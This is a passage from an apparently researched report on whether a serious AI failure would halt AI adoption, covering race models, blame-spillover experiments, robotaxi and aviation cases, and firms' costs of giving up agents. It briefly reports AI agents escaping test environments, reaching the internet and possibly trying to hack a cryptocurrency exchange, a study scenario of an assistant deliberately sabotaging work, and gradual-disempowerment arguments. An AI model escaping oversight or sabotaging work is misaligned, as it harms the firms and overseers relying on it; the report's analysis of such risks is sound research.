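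The model also assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, a player in the example would prefer zero to a loss of $10 billion, and a larger D would make waiting more attractive. The paper makes this point by comparing AGI to nuclear weapons, where the threat of retaliation can keep both sides from striking. It also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, in which cooperation becomes stable once the risk from unsafe AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. That model applies before a race begins, whereas the race model assumes one is already under way.

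Players could safely wait only if they could check on each other. According to the paper, independent audits and monitoring of computing hardware could calm the race while everyone is still far from AGI. Once one player gets close, though, its rival might rush out an unsafe system rather than lose.

### Whether the training pauses count against this view

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training after the summer's break-ins, and OpenAI paused again in September. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in late October that OpenAI had restarted training of its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access. The second pause seems to have lasted about a month.

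On one reading, the pauses prove that labs respond to failures. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may have been the first time a leading lab publicly slowed a model because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI also accepted a lasting increase in computing, estimating that monitoring adds roughly 20% to what the monitored models need to run. It seems to have become quicker to react as well. In May, tests continued after its staff saw agents reaching the internet, but in September it stopped running its most capable models within days of an escape. However, the September problem may have been worse than OpenAI reported. Kahn writes that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend.

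The other reading is that the race was intact as soon as the pauses ended. Nolan quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked in a post whether the pauses were a "success story" for the open letter. Even Roon wanted labs to act before they lost control next time. Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow development that outsiders could verify, which suggests it did not think voluntary pauses were enough.

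The pauses count against the claim that a failure would change nothing. They are easier to reconcile with the race model, because the harm from the runaway agents, such as losing control of a research cluster, would fall largely on OpenAI. A lab that stops to fix its own security might not stop for a danger it shares with everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused at around the same time and for only a few weeks, so neither gave the other much chance to get ahead. A lab that stayed paused while a competitor released a clearly better model would be much stronger evidence that a warning can outweigh competitive pressure.

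## Whether blame falls on one company or on the technology

When an AI agent fails badly, people can blame the company that made it and switch to a competitor's agent, or they can lose trust in all AI agents. Switching would do little to slow the spread of AI. The spread would halt only if people blamed the technology enough to put off new adopters across the whole market.

### How a failure can hurt or help rivals

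Blame spillover, which business researchers often call contagion, hurts a failing company's rivals. In the contrast effect, customers instead move to a rival they consider safer. Chang and Rim (2026), in *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover*, give two examples of spillover. After Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, people also lost trust in other carmakers, particularly German ones. When E. coli turned up in romaine lettuce in 2018, shoppers avoided other leafy greens until investigators traced the contamination to one region.

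Car recalls can hurt rival makers too. The American Marketing Association (2017) calls this a "perverse halo" and advises similar companies to stay quiet, avoid comparisons and promote models that differ from the recalled one.

Spillover and contrast can happen together. Suppose 100 firms use AI agents, 40 from one supplier and 60 from its rivals. After a failure, 15 of the supplier's customers switch to a rival and 5 give up agents. Six of the rivals' original customers also give up agents because they no longer trust any of them. The rivals now have 69 customers instead of 60, but the number of firms using agents has dropped from 100 to 89. Growth at a rival is therefore weak evidence that trust in the technology survived.

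Chang and Rim ran two experiments on why blame spreads. Participants read a mock newspaper article about an invented solar panel company. In one experiment the company had lied about its panels' efficiency, and in the other the panels had simply deteriorated. Each experiment had 209 participants in three groups. A control group read only that article, while the others first read either that the company had a record of such problems or that the problems were common across the industry. Everyone then rated the cause on a seven-point scale that ran from the company to the industry. Compared with the control group, the ratings moved as follows:

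| What participants read first | Lie about efficiency | Deteriorating panels |
|---|---|---|
| The company had done this before | 0.67 points towards the company | 0.53 points towards the company |
| The problem was common in the industry | 0.60 points towards the industry | 1.51 points towards the industry |

A company with a bad record therefore partly protects its rivals, because people see it as an exception. The effect on trust was smaller. Reading that the problem was common changed whom people blamed, which lowered their trust in the industry by 0.16 points in one experiment and 0.30 in the other. Few participants knew much about solar panels, and people may be harder to sway about products they use every day.

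### Experiments on AI failures

People may find it harder to tell AI systems apart than to tell people apart. Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested this in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), which reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants in total. In a typical experiment, participants read a news story about the state of Arkansas wrongly cutting a disabled woman's hours of care. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person in Kentucky was to make similar mistakes.

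Participants consistently expected more mistakes from the other algorithm than from the other person:

| Subject and participants | Number | Algorithm | Person | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, online workers | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security, representative US sample | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Benefit fraud, people in computing and technology | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
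| Unemployment benefits, online workers | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. A d of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen person from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 60% of the time. The difference is modest but appeared repeatedly, and people with a background in technology showed it as much as everyone else.

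Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are all alike. Participants rated the algorithms in such jobs as much more similar than the people who do them. When the researchers told participants that different contractors had built the states' algorithms and that these had very little in common, the gap almost disappeared (4.64 against 4.45). This is a rather crude test, since participants had more or less just been told the answer. Still, it suggests that a supplier could limit the spillover by explaining how its system differs from the one that failed.

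Human oversight also removed the gap. Participants who had read about a failed algorithm rated another algorithm 5.39 when it worked alone, but 4.30 when it assisted a person who made the final decision. An adopter worried about its customers' reaction might therefore keep the AI but have an employee make the final decisions, which would make the system less autonomous.

In a further experiment with 299 people, Longoni and colleagues described the same mistake as an algorithm's, a person's or a brand's. The expected likelihood of another failure was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. The gap between algorithm and brand (d = 0.71) suggests that a headline about a rogue AI would damage other suppliers more than a headline about a careless company would, even if both described the same event.

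These experiments show that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. But every participant read about one or the other, so the experiments cannot show how much an algorithm's failure lowered trust in other algorithms.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) did include participants who read about no wrongdoing. In one version of the story, an office assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupts everyone else's work. In the harmless version, it installs ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, were to behave immorally.

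The first experiment had 720 participants and compared chatbot assistants with human personal assistants. The sabotage worsened opinions of both groups by similar amounts. The second had 684 participants, gave the assistant the name Ezal, and asked about AIs and humans in general:

| Group that participants rated | After harmless behaviour | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
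| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Reading about one AI's sabotage worsened participants' ratings of AIs in general by 1.1 points (d of roughly 0.8), while reading about one person's sabotage barely changed their ratings of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it concerns how much opinion changed. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs less likely than humans to behave badly. Opinion of AI may drop more because it starts fairly high, in which case a second or third scandal might have less effect than the first.

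The size of the shift also depended on the question. Belief that AIs would do good things, such as saving someone in danger, fell by only about 0.2 points. Manoli and colleagues excluded about 18% of the people recruited for each experiment because they failed a basic check, such as whether the assistant was a human or an AI. People who skim the news may be just as confused.

### From opinions to use

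Most of these ratings are opinions about a made-up or distant event, collected minutes after people read about it. The participants did not need the technology to get work done, nor did they have a contract to cancel. Longoni and colleagues came a little closer to measuring behaviour by asking whether people would apply for public services that an algorithm handled. People who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply than those who had read about a person's, by between half a point and one point on a seven-point scale. But this was still only a stated intention, and someone who needs disability benefits may have to apply anyway.

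Later research has extended these findings to people's choices. *One Bad Apple* (2024) used an experiment to study how one algorithm's poor performance affects aversion to unrelated ones. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, report that it found people were less willing to use those other algorithms. In their own experiment, 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. At each of 7,200 decisions, they could accept the AI's answer or act on their own.

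In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people carried their opinion of an AI from one job to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated its accuracy at the end of one job, they expected 3 to 4 points more at the start of the next, and these beliefs strongly predicted whether they accepted its answers. If losses of trust carry over in the same way, a 20-point drop after a failure would lower expectations of the AI by 6 to 8 points in an unrelated job. People also changed their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted. However, all three jobs involved the same AI, so the experiment is more relevant to an adopter taking away one of an agent's tasks than to blame spreading to another supplier.

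The type of failure probably also matters. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces an abstract describing experiments in which people assumed that AI finds the same tasks difficult as humans do. They read too much into an AI's failures at tasks that are easy for people and its successes at hard ones. An agent that mishandles a simple refund might therefore damage confidence in AI's competence more than one that hacks into a well-defended company.

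Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought less badly of a brand when an algorithm caused harm than when a person did. If both findings hold outside the laboratory, an AI failure would damage the company's own reputation less than a human error would, but it would damage the reputation of other companies' AI more. That would weaken one of a company's main reasons to be careful.

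### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars are the best case for comparing these experiments with real behaviour, because the failures were public, the cars acted on their own, and passengers could refuse to get in.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Arizona barred Uber from testing, and prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company.

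The crash had some effect beyond Uber. Toyota and Nvidia briefly paused their road tests. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of US drivers who were too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, although a fatal Tesla crash in the same month as Uber's may also have contributed. Waymo, Google's sister company, tried to benefit from the contrast with Uber. Within days, its chief executive said he was confident its cars would have coped. That December, Waymo started a paid service in the Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe, at first with staff behind the wheel. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020.

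In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) cites an independent engineering consultant who concluded that no prudent human driver in the robotaxi's place could have avoided hitting her. But the robotaxi then dragged her 20 feet, and Cruise's first report to regulators left this out. She survived with severe injuries.

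California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the accident and said one reason was that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and cited growing competition and the cost of expansion. The accident was probably only part of the reason, though losing more than a year must have made it harder for Cruise to compete with Waymo.

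California licensed each company separately, so it could stop Cruise without stopping Waymo. In March 2024 it allowed Waymo to expand into Los Angeles. Waymo's business then grew very quickly. The figures from April 2025 onwards come from FutureSearch, a forecasting site that collects the company's announcements:

| Date | Waymo rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | About 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
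| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 |

Some of this growth must have come from people who would otherwise have used Cruise, but it is impossible to say how much because Waymo was also adding cars and cities. Still, Cruise's disgrace did not stop Waymo from growing. In early 2025 about six in ten US drivers still told the American Automobile Association that they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Waymo did not need most of them as passengers, because a few hundred thousand willing riders were enough to keep its cars busy.

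Waymo's own failures are a harder test. In December 2025 it recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child at low speed near a school in Santa Monica, and Claims Journal (2026) reports that federal regulators opened investigations. In May Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) notes that Waymo does not disclose the size of its fleet, and the recall gave one of the few exact counts.

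By then, other companies were also in trouble. The Next Web (2026) reports that more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze in traffic in Wuhan in April, and that US regulators opened an investigation into Uber's partner Avride after 16 crashes in four months in Dallas. If several failures in quick succession were enough to turn people against a technology, people should have turned against robotaxis in the summer of 2026.

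Waymo's ridership may have suffered a little. Its official figure has barely moved since March, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) describes a sluggish summer in California. In September, however, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there, its highest monthly total. FutureSearch reports that Waymo's weekly driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November. Those miles overstate demand, because Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a passenger. The slower growth could mean that the accidents put some people off, or that Waymo added cars faster than it found customers.

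Waymo kept expanding. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities. In October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). This expansion is much stronger evidence than an opinion survey, but none of Waymo's failures was as shocking as the dragging in San Francisco. The market is also small enough for a company to keep growing while most of the public stays away.

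### The Comet and the 737 MAX

Aviation has had deadlier failures, and most of the blame stayed with the maker. The British Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people, and the rest stopped flying. Investigators traced the break-ups to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin. A redesigned Comet returned in 1958, but Boeing's 707 started crossing the Atlantic within weeks and sold far better. Other makers could study the British findings and design around the weakness. One maker's disaster did not end jet travel, even though it was still new, as AI agents are now.

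The 737 MAX is a closer parallel because software was at fault. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after an automated system responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the United States did not clear it to fly until November 2020. Boeing delivered fewer than half as many airliners in 2019 as its rival Airbus. The number of air passengers still grew that year, to about 4.5 billion.

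The contrast effect was weaker than Boeing's losses suggest. Airbus had a waiting list of several years, so many airlines kept their orders for the MAX. Passengers could keep flying because most planes did not have the faulty system, and regulators could ground the MAX alone. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Knight Capital's accident ruined the firm while automated trading continued.

### What would make blame for AI agents general

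The 2026 break-ins had some of the features that spread blame. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed failures within about two months, which resembles the industry-wide problem in Chang and Rim's experiments. But participants in those experiments learned that the problem was common before they read about the company, whereas the public heard about OpenAI first. Anyone who stopped following the news in July could reasonably have thought the break-ins were OpenAI's problem.

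Many commentators blamed faulty test set-ups, which puts several labs at fault but not necessarily the agents their customers use. That explanation would not protect suppliers from blame if an agent failed in ordinary use, for example by emptying customers' bank accounts.

Blame could still spread to the technology as a whole if the failure had a cause that other companies' agents share. Boeing's faulty system was on one model of aeroplane, but OpenAI and Anthropic both named reinforcement learning as a source of their agents' behaviour, and reinforcement learning is a standard way to train agents. If investigators concluded that this kind of training reliably produces agents that break rules, customers would have good reason to distrust agents from any lab that uses it, rather than just assuming that all algorithms are alike.

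Blame could also spread because many adopters run agents on the same model. A single fault could then cause seemingly separate failures at a bank, an airline and a hospital on the same day. Engineers would trace these to one company's mistake, but the public might think AI was failing everywhere. Few patients know which model their hospital uses, so they could not easily blame its maker, and the hospital would have good reason to blame "the AI".

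Concealing a failure would probably keep more of the blame on one company. Cruise's incomplete report gave California a reason to distrust Cruise in particular. OpenAI, by contrast, came forward within days. De Freitas adds that people blame a company more when it has overstated what its AI can do. If a lab hid a serious failure and a journalist exposed it, rivals could plausibly present the problem as that lab's dishonesty and keep their customers.

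The contrast effect also depends on having a rival that looks safer. Cruise's passengers could switch to Waymo, but a firm that left OpenAI after the break-ins for Anthropic, Google or Meta would have moved to a lab with a similar problem. It could have chosen a supplier that had reported no incidents, but a lack of reports is poor evidence of safety when reporting is voluntary. Robotaxi companies must report serious crashes to US regulators, so it is harder for them to look safe by keeping quiet. If customers favor AI suppliers with no known incidents, suppliers will have a reason to stop disclosing incidents.

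## Whether users could afford to give autonomous AI up

A user that distrusts every supplier's agents may still keep using them, because it could lose more by giving them up than it risks by keeping them. A shop that switches off its agents, for example, still has to answer its customers. Whether it does so depends on how much the agents are worth to it, what could replace them and what competing shops do.

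### The adopter's choice

An adopter can compare its AI system with the best other way of doing the same job. It should keep the system if:

B − pL − C > S

- B is the yearly benefit of the system, after paying the supplier.
- p is the chance, as the adopter sees it, of a serious failure in any one year.
- L is what such a failure would cost the adopter.
- C is the yearly cost of any safety measures.
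- S is the yearly value of the best substitute.

A hypothetical firm has an autonomous AI system that brings in $1 million a year. The firm estimates a 1% chance each year of a serious failure, which would cost it $20 million. The expected loss is $0.2 million a year, so the system is worth $0.8 million a year. Then a similar system fails at another company, and the firm raises its estimate to 3%. The expected loss triples to $0.6 million, and the system's value falls to $0.4 million.

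The firm could add a guardrail that costs $0.1 million a year and halves the chance of failure, or it could move to a substitute worth $0.7 million. These are its options, in millions of dollars a year:

| Option | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system as it is | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Keep it and add the guardrail | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Use the substitute | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Before the news, the guardrail barely covered its cost. Afterwards it is clearly worth having, but the substitute is better still, so the firm should drop the system. With the guardrail in place, the firm should switch to the substitute once it puts the yearly chance of failure above 2%. If the substitute were worth only $0.5 million, the firm should keep the system until that chance passed 4%. The same news could therefore lead one firm to drop its agents and another to buy better controls.

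The decision also depends on who would pay for the failure. If the firm had only $5 million to lose, it would go bankrupt before paying the other $15 million. Its expected loss at 3% would be $0.15 million, so the unprotected system would still be worth $0.85 million to it. Many steamboat owners were in this position. A small company may be the least willing to stop, even though its customers face the same danger.

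### What competitors do to the choice

If the firm's rivals keep their AI systems, it could lose customers by dropping its own. If that would lose it $0.2 million a year to faster or cheaper rivals, the substitute is worth $0.5 million, and the firm should keep the system with the guardrail. If all its rivals dropped theirs at the same time, it would lose no customers and the substitute would be best again. Every firm in the industry could prefer that outcome and still wait for the others to drop theirs first.

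Competition can also discourage the use of AI. After a frightening failure, some customers might pay extra for a bank where people make the decisions, which would make human decision-makers more valuable to banks.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to favour AI until people have very little control left. Their argument about the economy goes roughly like this:

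1. AI systems become better and faster than people at decisions such as where to invest and how much stock to order.
2. Firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind firms that hand over authority, and may eventually go out of business.
3. Investors prefer firms that rely on AI, because a company can copy an AI system for the price of computing power but needs years to train an expert.
4. Firms and workers expect all this, so they invest less in human skills. That makes AI harder to do without.
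5. Businesses and governments stop needing people's work, and people lose much of the influence that came with being needed.

This can happen without any AI seeking power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar case but emphasizes speed more. It argues that once AI runs some firms' operations, the others need more AI to keep up. If either account is right, every firm could conclude from a visible failure that it depends too heavily on AI, and each could still be unable to give it up.

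*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A bad enough failure might interrupt it. But the argument about firms requires only that a few competitors carry on, so it might still hold if a failure stopped some of them.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show how firms can harm themselves through competition even when they see the harm coming. In their model the harm is lost sales, because workers who lose their jobs buy less. For example:

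1. A worker costs $100,000 a year and an AI system does the same job for $30,000, so a firm saves $70,000 by replacing the worker.
2. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits. Half of the other $70,000 would have gone on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35,000 in sales.
3. If the industry has ten equal firms, the one that replaced the worker bears only a tenth of that, or $3,500.

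The firm gains $66,500, while the industry as a whole gains only $35,000. Some jobs are harder to automate than others, which limits how much each firm automates, but with these numbers the firms still automate almost twice as much as would be best for them jointly. Each firm does so whatever the others decide, so a voluntary agreement to automate less would collapse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on automation could solve the problem.

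Their model does not include accidents, but the harm from an accident can spread in the same way. When a whole industry is blamed for one, a firm that gives up its agents bears the full loss but shares the benefit with all its rivals.

However, the result depends heavily on how much AI saves. If the AI system cost $95,000 instead of $30,000, replacing a worker would save only $5,000. In an industry of seven firms or fewer, each firm's share of the lost sales would be at least that much, and none of them would automate.

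Firms seem to feel some pressure to deploy AI quickly. Deloitte (2026) surveyed 200 finance chiefs at North American organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, and Equipment Finance Advisor reports that 59% mentioned having to balance that pressure against AI's risks. The pressure could come from competitors, but it could just as well come from boards reacting to news about AI.

### How much firms gain from AI

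Most firms that used AI had gained little from it by early 2026, whereas they should have been outperforming other firms if it were too profitable to give up. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had not affected productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. A firm could probably survive giving up a gain of that size, though it would notice the loss.

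*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant.

That small group matters most for the argument about competition. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large US companies in the early stages of adoption were 1% to 3% less profitable than those without AI, while companies that had built it deeply into their work were around 6% more profitable. So a company that had only just started might lose nothing by stopping, but a deep adopter could lose a lot. Deep adopters made up 5.7% of the companies in 2025, mostly in the technology sector. Part of their advantage may not come from AI, since a company already doing well can more easily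 afford an ambitious project.

A rough calculation suggests that the typical firm's gain from AI is worthwhile but modest. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives, mostly around the end of 2025. They calculated that AI had raised revenue per employee by about 0.6% that year, with gains above 2% in finance and highly skilled services. According to the paper's *AI Survey Appendix*, the median firm had revenue of $46 million and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. A 0.6% gain would bring such a firm about $276,000 in extra revenue, and AI would cover its cost if the firm kept roughly an eighth of that as profit.

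When asked directly, executives estimate that AI raised productivity by 1.8% in 2025, three times the calculated figure. Baslandze and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit is real but has not yet shown up in revenue. Even if their estimate is too high, executives will act on it when deciding whether to drop AI, so firms are probably more reluctant to stop than the measured gains imply.

Some of the benefit also goes to employees. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), based on a survey of Korean workers, concludes that part of the time AI saves turns into leisure at work. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. A company could therefore ban AI with little loss of profit and still face a lot of resistance from its staff, some of whom might keep using it privately.

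Some firms are already using AI more selectively because of its cost. *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (McWilliams, 2026) reports an EY survey in which most senior leaders were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs, the charges for the amount of text a model processes. ESG Dive reports that many business leaders now push employees to use AI tools for a narrower set of tasks. If firms will cut back to save money, they can presumably also cut back to avoid a danger. But they are likely to cut the least valuable uses first, and the remaining uses will be harder to give up.

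This evidence weakens the claim that AI's payoffs are irresistible, but it applies less to autonomous agents than to AI in general. The most common use in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues was generating text, and AI has improved quickly since the executives answered. Large organisations are expanding their use of agents fastest. In August 2026, 40% of McKinsey's respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. If agents turn out to be much more profitable than chatbots, giving them up will become hard for large companies well before it does for small ones.

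### What could do the job instead

Most firms still have the staff to do the work without autonomous AI. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, half of the executives said AI would not replace any roles at their company, while 44% described at least some replacement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite two companies that have gone much further. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026 and said that AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. Salesforce, a business software company, replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. If those agents failed, Salesforce could not simply ask the old team to take over.

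Ordinary software can replace an agent where the rules are clear. A program can refund any unopened item within 30 days of purchase, but it cannot judge a long complaint about a parcel that arrived late and damaged. Some firms also rely on agents to build their ordinary software. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. That software would keep running if the firm switched off the agents, but somebody would have to learn how it works before repairing it.

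The cheapest substitute is usually the same AI with a person approving its actions. The firm keeps its supplier and the connections to its own data, and employees keep using a tool they know. In the invented example, suppose an approver costs $0.2 million a year and catches nine out of ten failures. The chance of failure drops from 3% to 0.3%, so the system is worth $0.74 million, more than either the guardrail at $0.6 million or the outright substitute at $0.7 million. Before the news, adding an approver would have been slightly worse than leaving the agent alone. The news would therefore justify requiring human approval, but not giving up the AI.

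Approval costs little only if there are few actions to approve. If an agent takes 1,000 consequential actions a week and each takes two minutes to check, a person would need about 33 hours, which is nearly a full-time job. Checking only the riskiest 50 would take less than two hours. Approval also slows the work, and speed is a large part of AI's appeal to firms. In Deloitte's *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning* (2026), 81% of the companies surveyed said AI had sped up their decisions and execution. If slower service cost the invented firm more than $140,000 a year in lost business, the guardrail would become the better choice. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this to happen more often as AI gets faster.

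The approver also has to pay attention. A person who catches nothing adds $0.2 million in costs and leaves the chance of failure at 3%, so the system is worth only $0.2 million. To beat the substitute, the person must catch at least five failures in six. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by Bastani and Cachon which found that motivating people to check properly becomes prohibitively expensive as AI gets more reliable. Someone who finds one mistake a year has less reason to keep looking than someone who finds one every morning, and will soon start to skim.

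Many finance departments already check AI's work. *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a Datarails survey in which a vast majority of finance chiefs did not trust AI to produce board-ready material. Datarails sells software to finance teams, so it has an interest in the subject. A department that already checks everything its AI produces has given it little autonomy to take away, so another company's failure would not change the department's routine much.

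### The cost of going back

Cancelling an AI subscription is easy. Subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at large ones, according to Baslandze and colleagues, so most firms have no expensive equipment to write off. A utility that closes a reactor, by contrast, loses billions. But a firm that stops renting AI can start again within days, so many firms would probably only pause their use.

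The greater difficulty would be doing the work without AI. Staff who have stopped doing a job get worse at it, and new employees may never have learned it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) cites *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a paper by Liu and colleagues whose title states its finding. Kulveit and colleagues add that skills can decline even before a job is automated, because people don't want to train for work that AI may soon do.

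Firms also reorganise around AI. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the most successful adopters had redesigned their work from scratch, while others had added AI to their existing routines. So the companies that gain most from AI have also dismantled the most of their old way of working. To go back, a delivery company that had replaced 30 dispatchers with one agent would need 30 new employees, as well as the schedules, training and managers that made the old department work.

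Suppose returning to the old way would cost the invented firm $0.5 million in hiring and training. Spread over five years, that cost reduces the substitute's value by $0.1 million a year, to $0.6 million, the same as the guarded AI system's. If the firm expected the scare to pass within a year, it would be paying $0.5 million for an advantage of $0.1 million, and it should keep the AI system. Rebuilding the department would pay off only if the scare lasted more than five years.

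According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would need several business days or longer even to pause their use of AI if costs exceeded approved limits. The question was about budgets, and firms would presumably act faster if an agent were draining customers' accounts. But several days is a very long time for software to malfunction, since Knight Capital's accident took only 45 minutes. The survey also didn't measure how long organisations could manage after the pause. A hospital might need a week to switch off its scheduling agent and then run perfectly well on phone calls, while an online bank might switch off its fraud detection in a minute and have serious problems by the evening.

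Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about a month in 2023, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found in a working paper that the effects on productivity varied between users. The ban is weak evidence of what a similar ban would do now, because few firms had rebuilt their work around a chatbot that was then only four months old.

### Where stopping is easy and where it is hard

Differences between tasks probably matter more than differences between firms. These are judgements about typical cases:

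| Use of AI | What could replace it | How hard it would be to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting reports and advertisements | The employees who already edit the drafts | Easy |
| Paying routine refunds | Fixed rules for simple claims and a clerk for the rest | Fairly easy |
| Writing software | Programmers, alone or approving each change | Fairly easy, unless agents wrote most of the existing code |
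| Customer service after large job cuts | New staff or an outside call centre | Hard for several months |
| Spending money in real time | Approval for large purchases and caps on small ones | Hard, because waiting for approval defeats much of the purpose |
| Blocking automated cyberattacks | Older security software, with people investigating later | Very hard, because attackers would keep their own AI |

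*AI Agents Are Spending. Are CFOs in Control?* (Gutierrez, 2026) warns that financial controls are struggling to keep up with agents that spend money in real time. If an agent buys advertising space as prices change every second, having a manager approve each purchase would be close to useless, because the price would change before the manager responded. A company worried about that agent could instead cap its daily budget or go back to buying space in advance.

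Firms could most easily stop using AI for drafting, but they would have little reason to, because a bad draft rarely causes a disaster. A failure in a system that blocks cyberattacks could be terrible, but so could switching it off. Users seem most likely to give up an agent where it can do serious harm and the people who used to do its job are still there. For example, if an agent that fills prescriptions poisoned several patients, a hospital with a full staff of pharmacists could put them back in charge the same day.

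## Who has the power to stop it

A firm that is too dependent on its AI agents to give them up may still lose them if a government makes the supplier switch them off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew them that evening, and both were available again 19 days later.

### Many adopters, few suppliers

AI agents have many adopters but only a few leading suppliers, so a halt could come from thousands of adopters each deciding to stop using them, or from one order telling a supplier to stop providing them.

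Suppose 1,000 firms use AI agents and 400 of them depend on the same supplier. For those 400 to stop voluntarily, the managers of each firm would have to decide to, which would probably take months. A government order to the supplier could cut them all off in an evening. But if 350 of them had moved to a competitor by the end of the week, the number of firms using agents would have fallen by only 5%. A government that wanted a halt would have to order every important supplier to cut off its customers, or ban firms from using agents.

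Industry regulators can stop the use of autonomous AI within their own field. A bank regulator could tell every bank it supervises to stop letting agents approve loans, much as aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX. After a failure in a hospital or a cockpit, an order like this seems more likely than a general ban, because the regulator already has the power to issue one.

### The order to Anthropic

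Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security.

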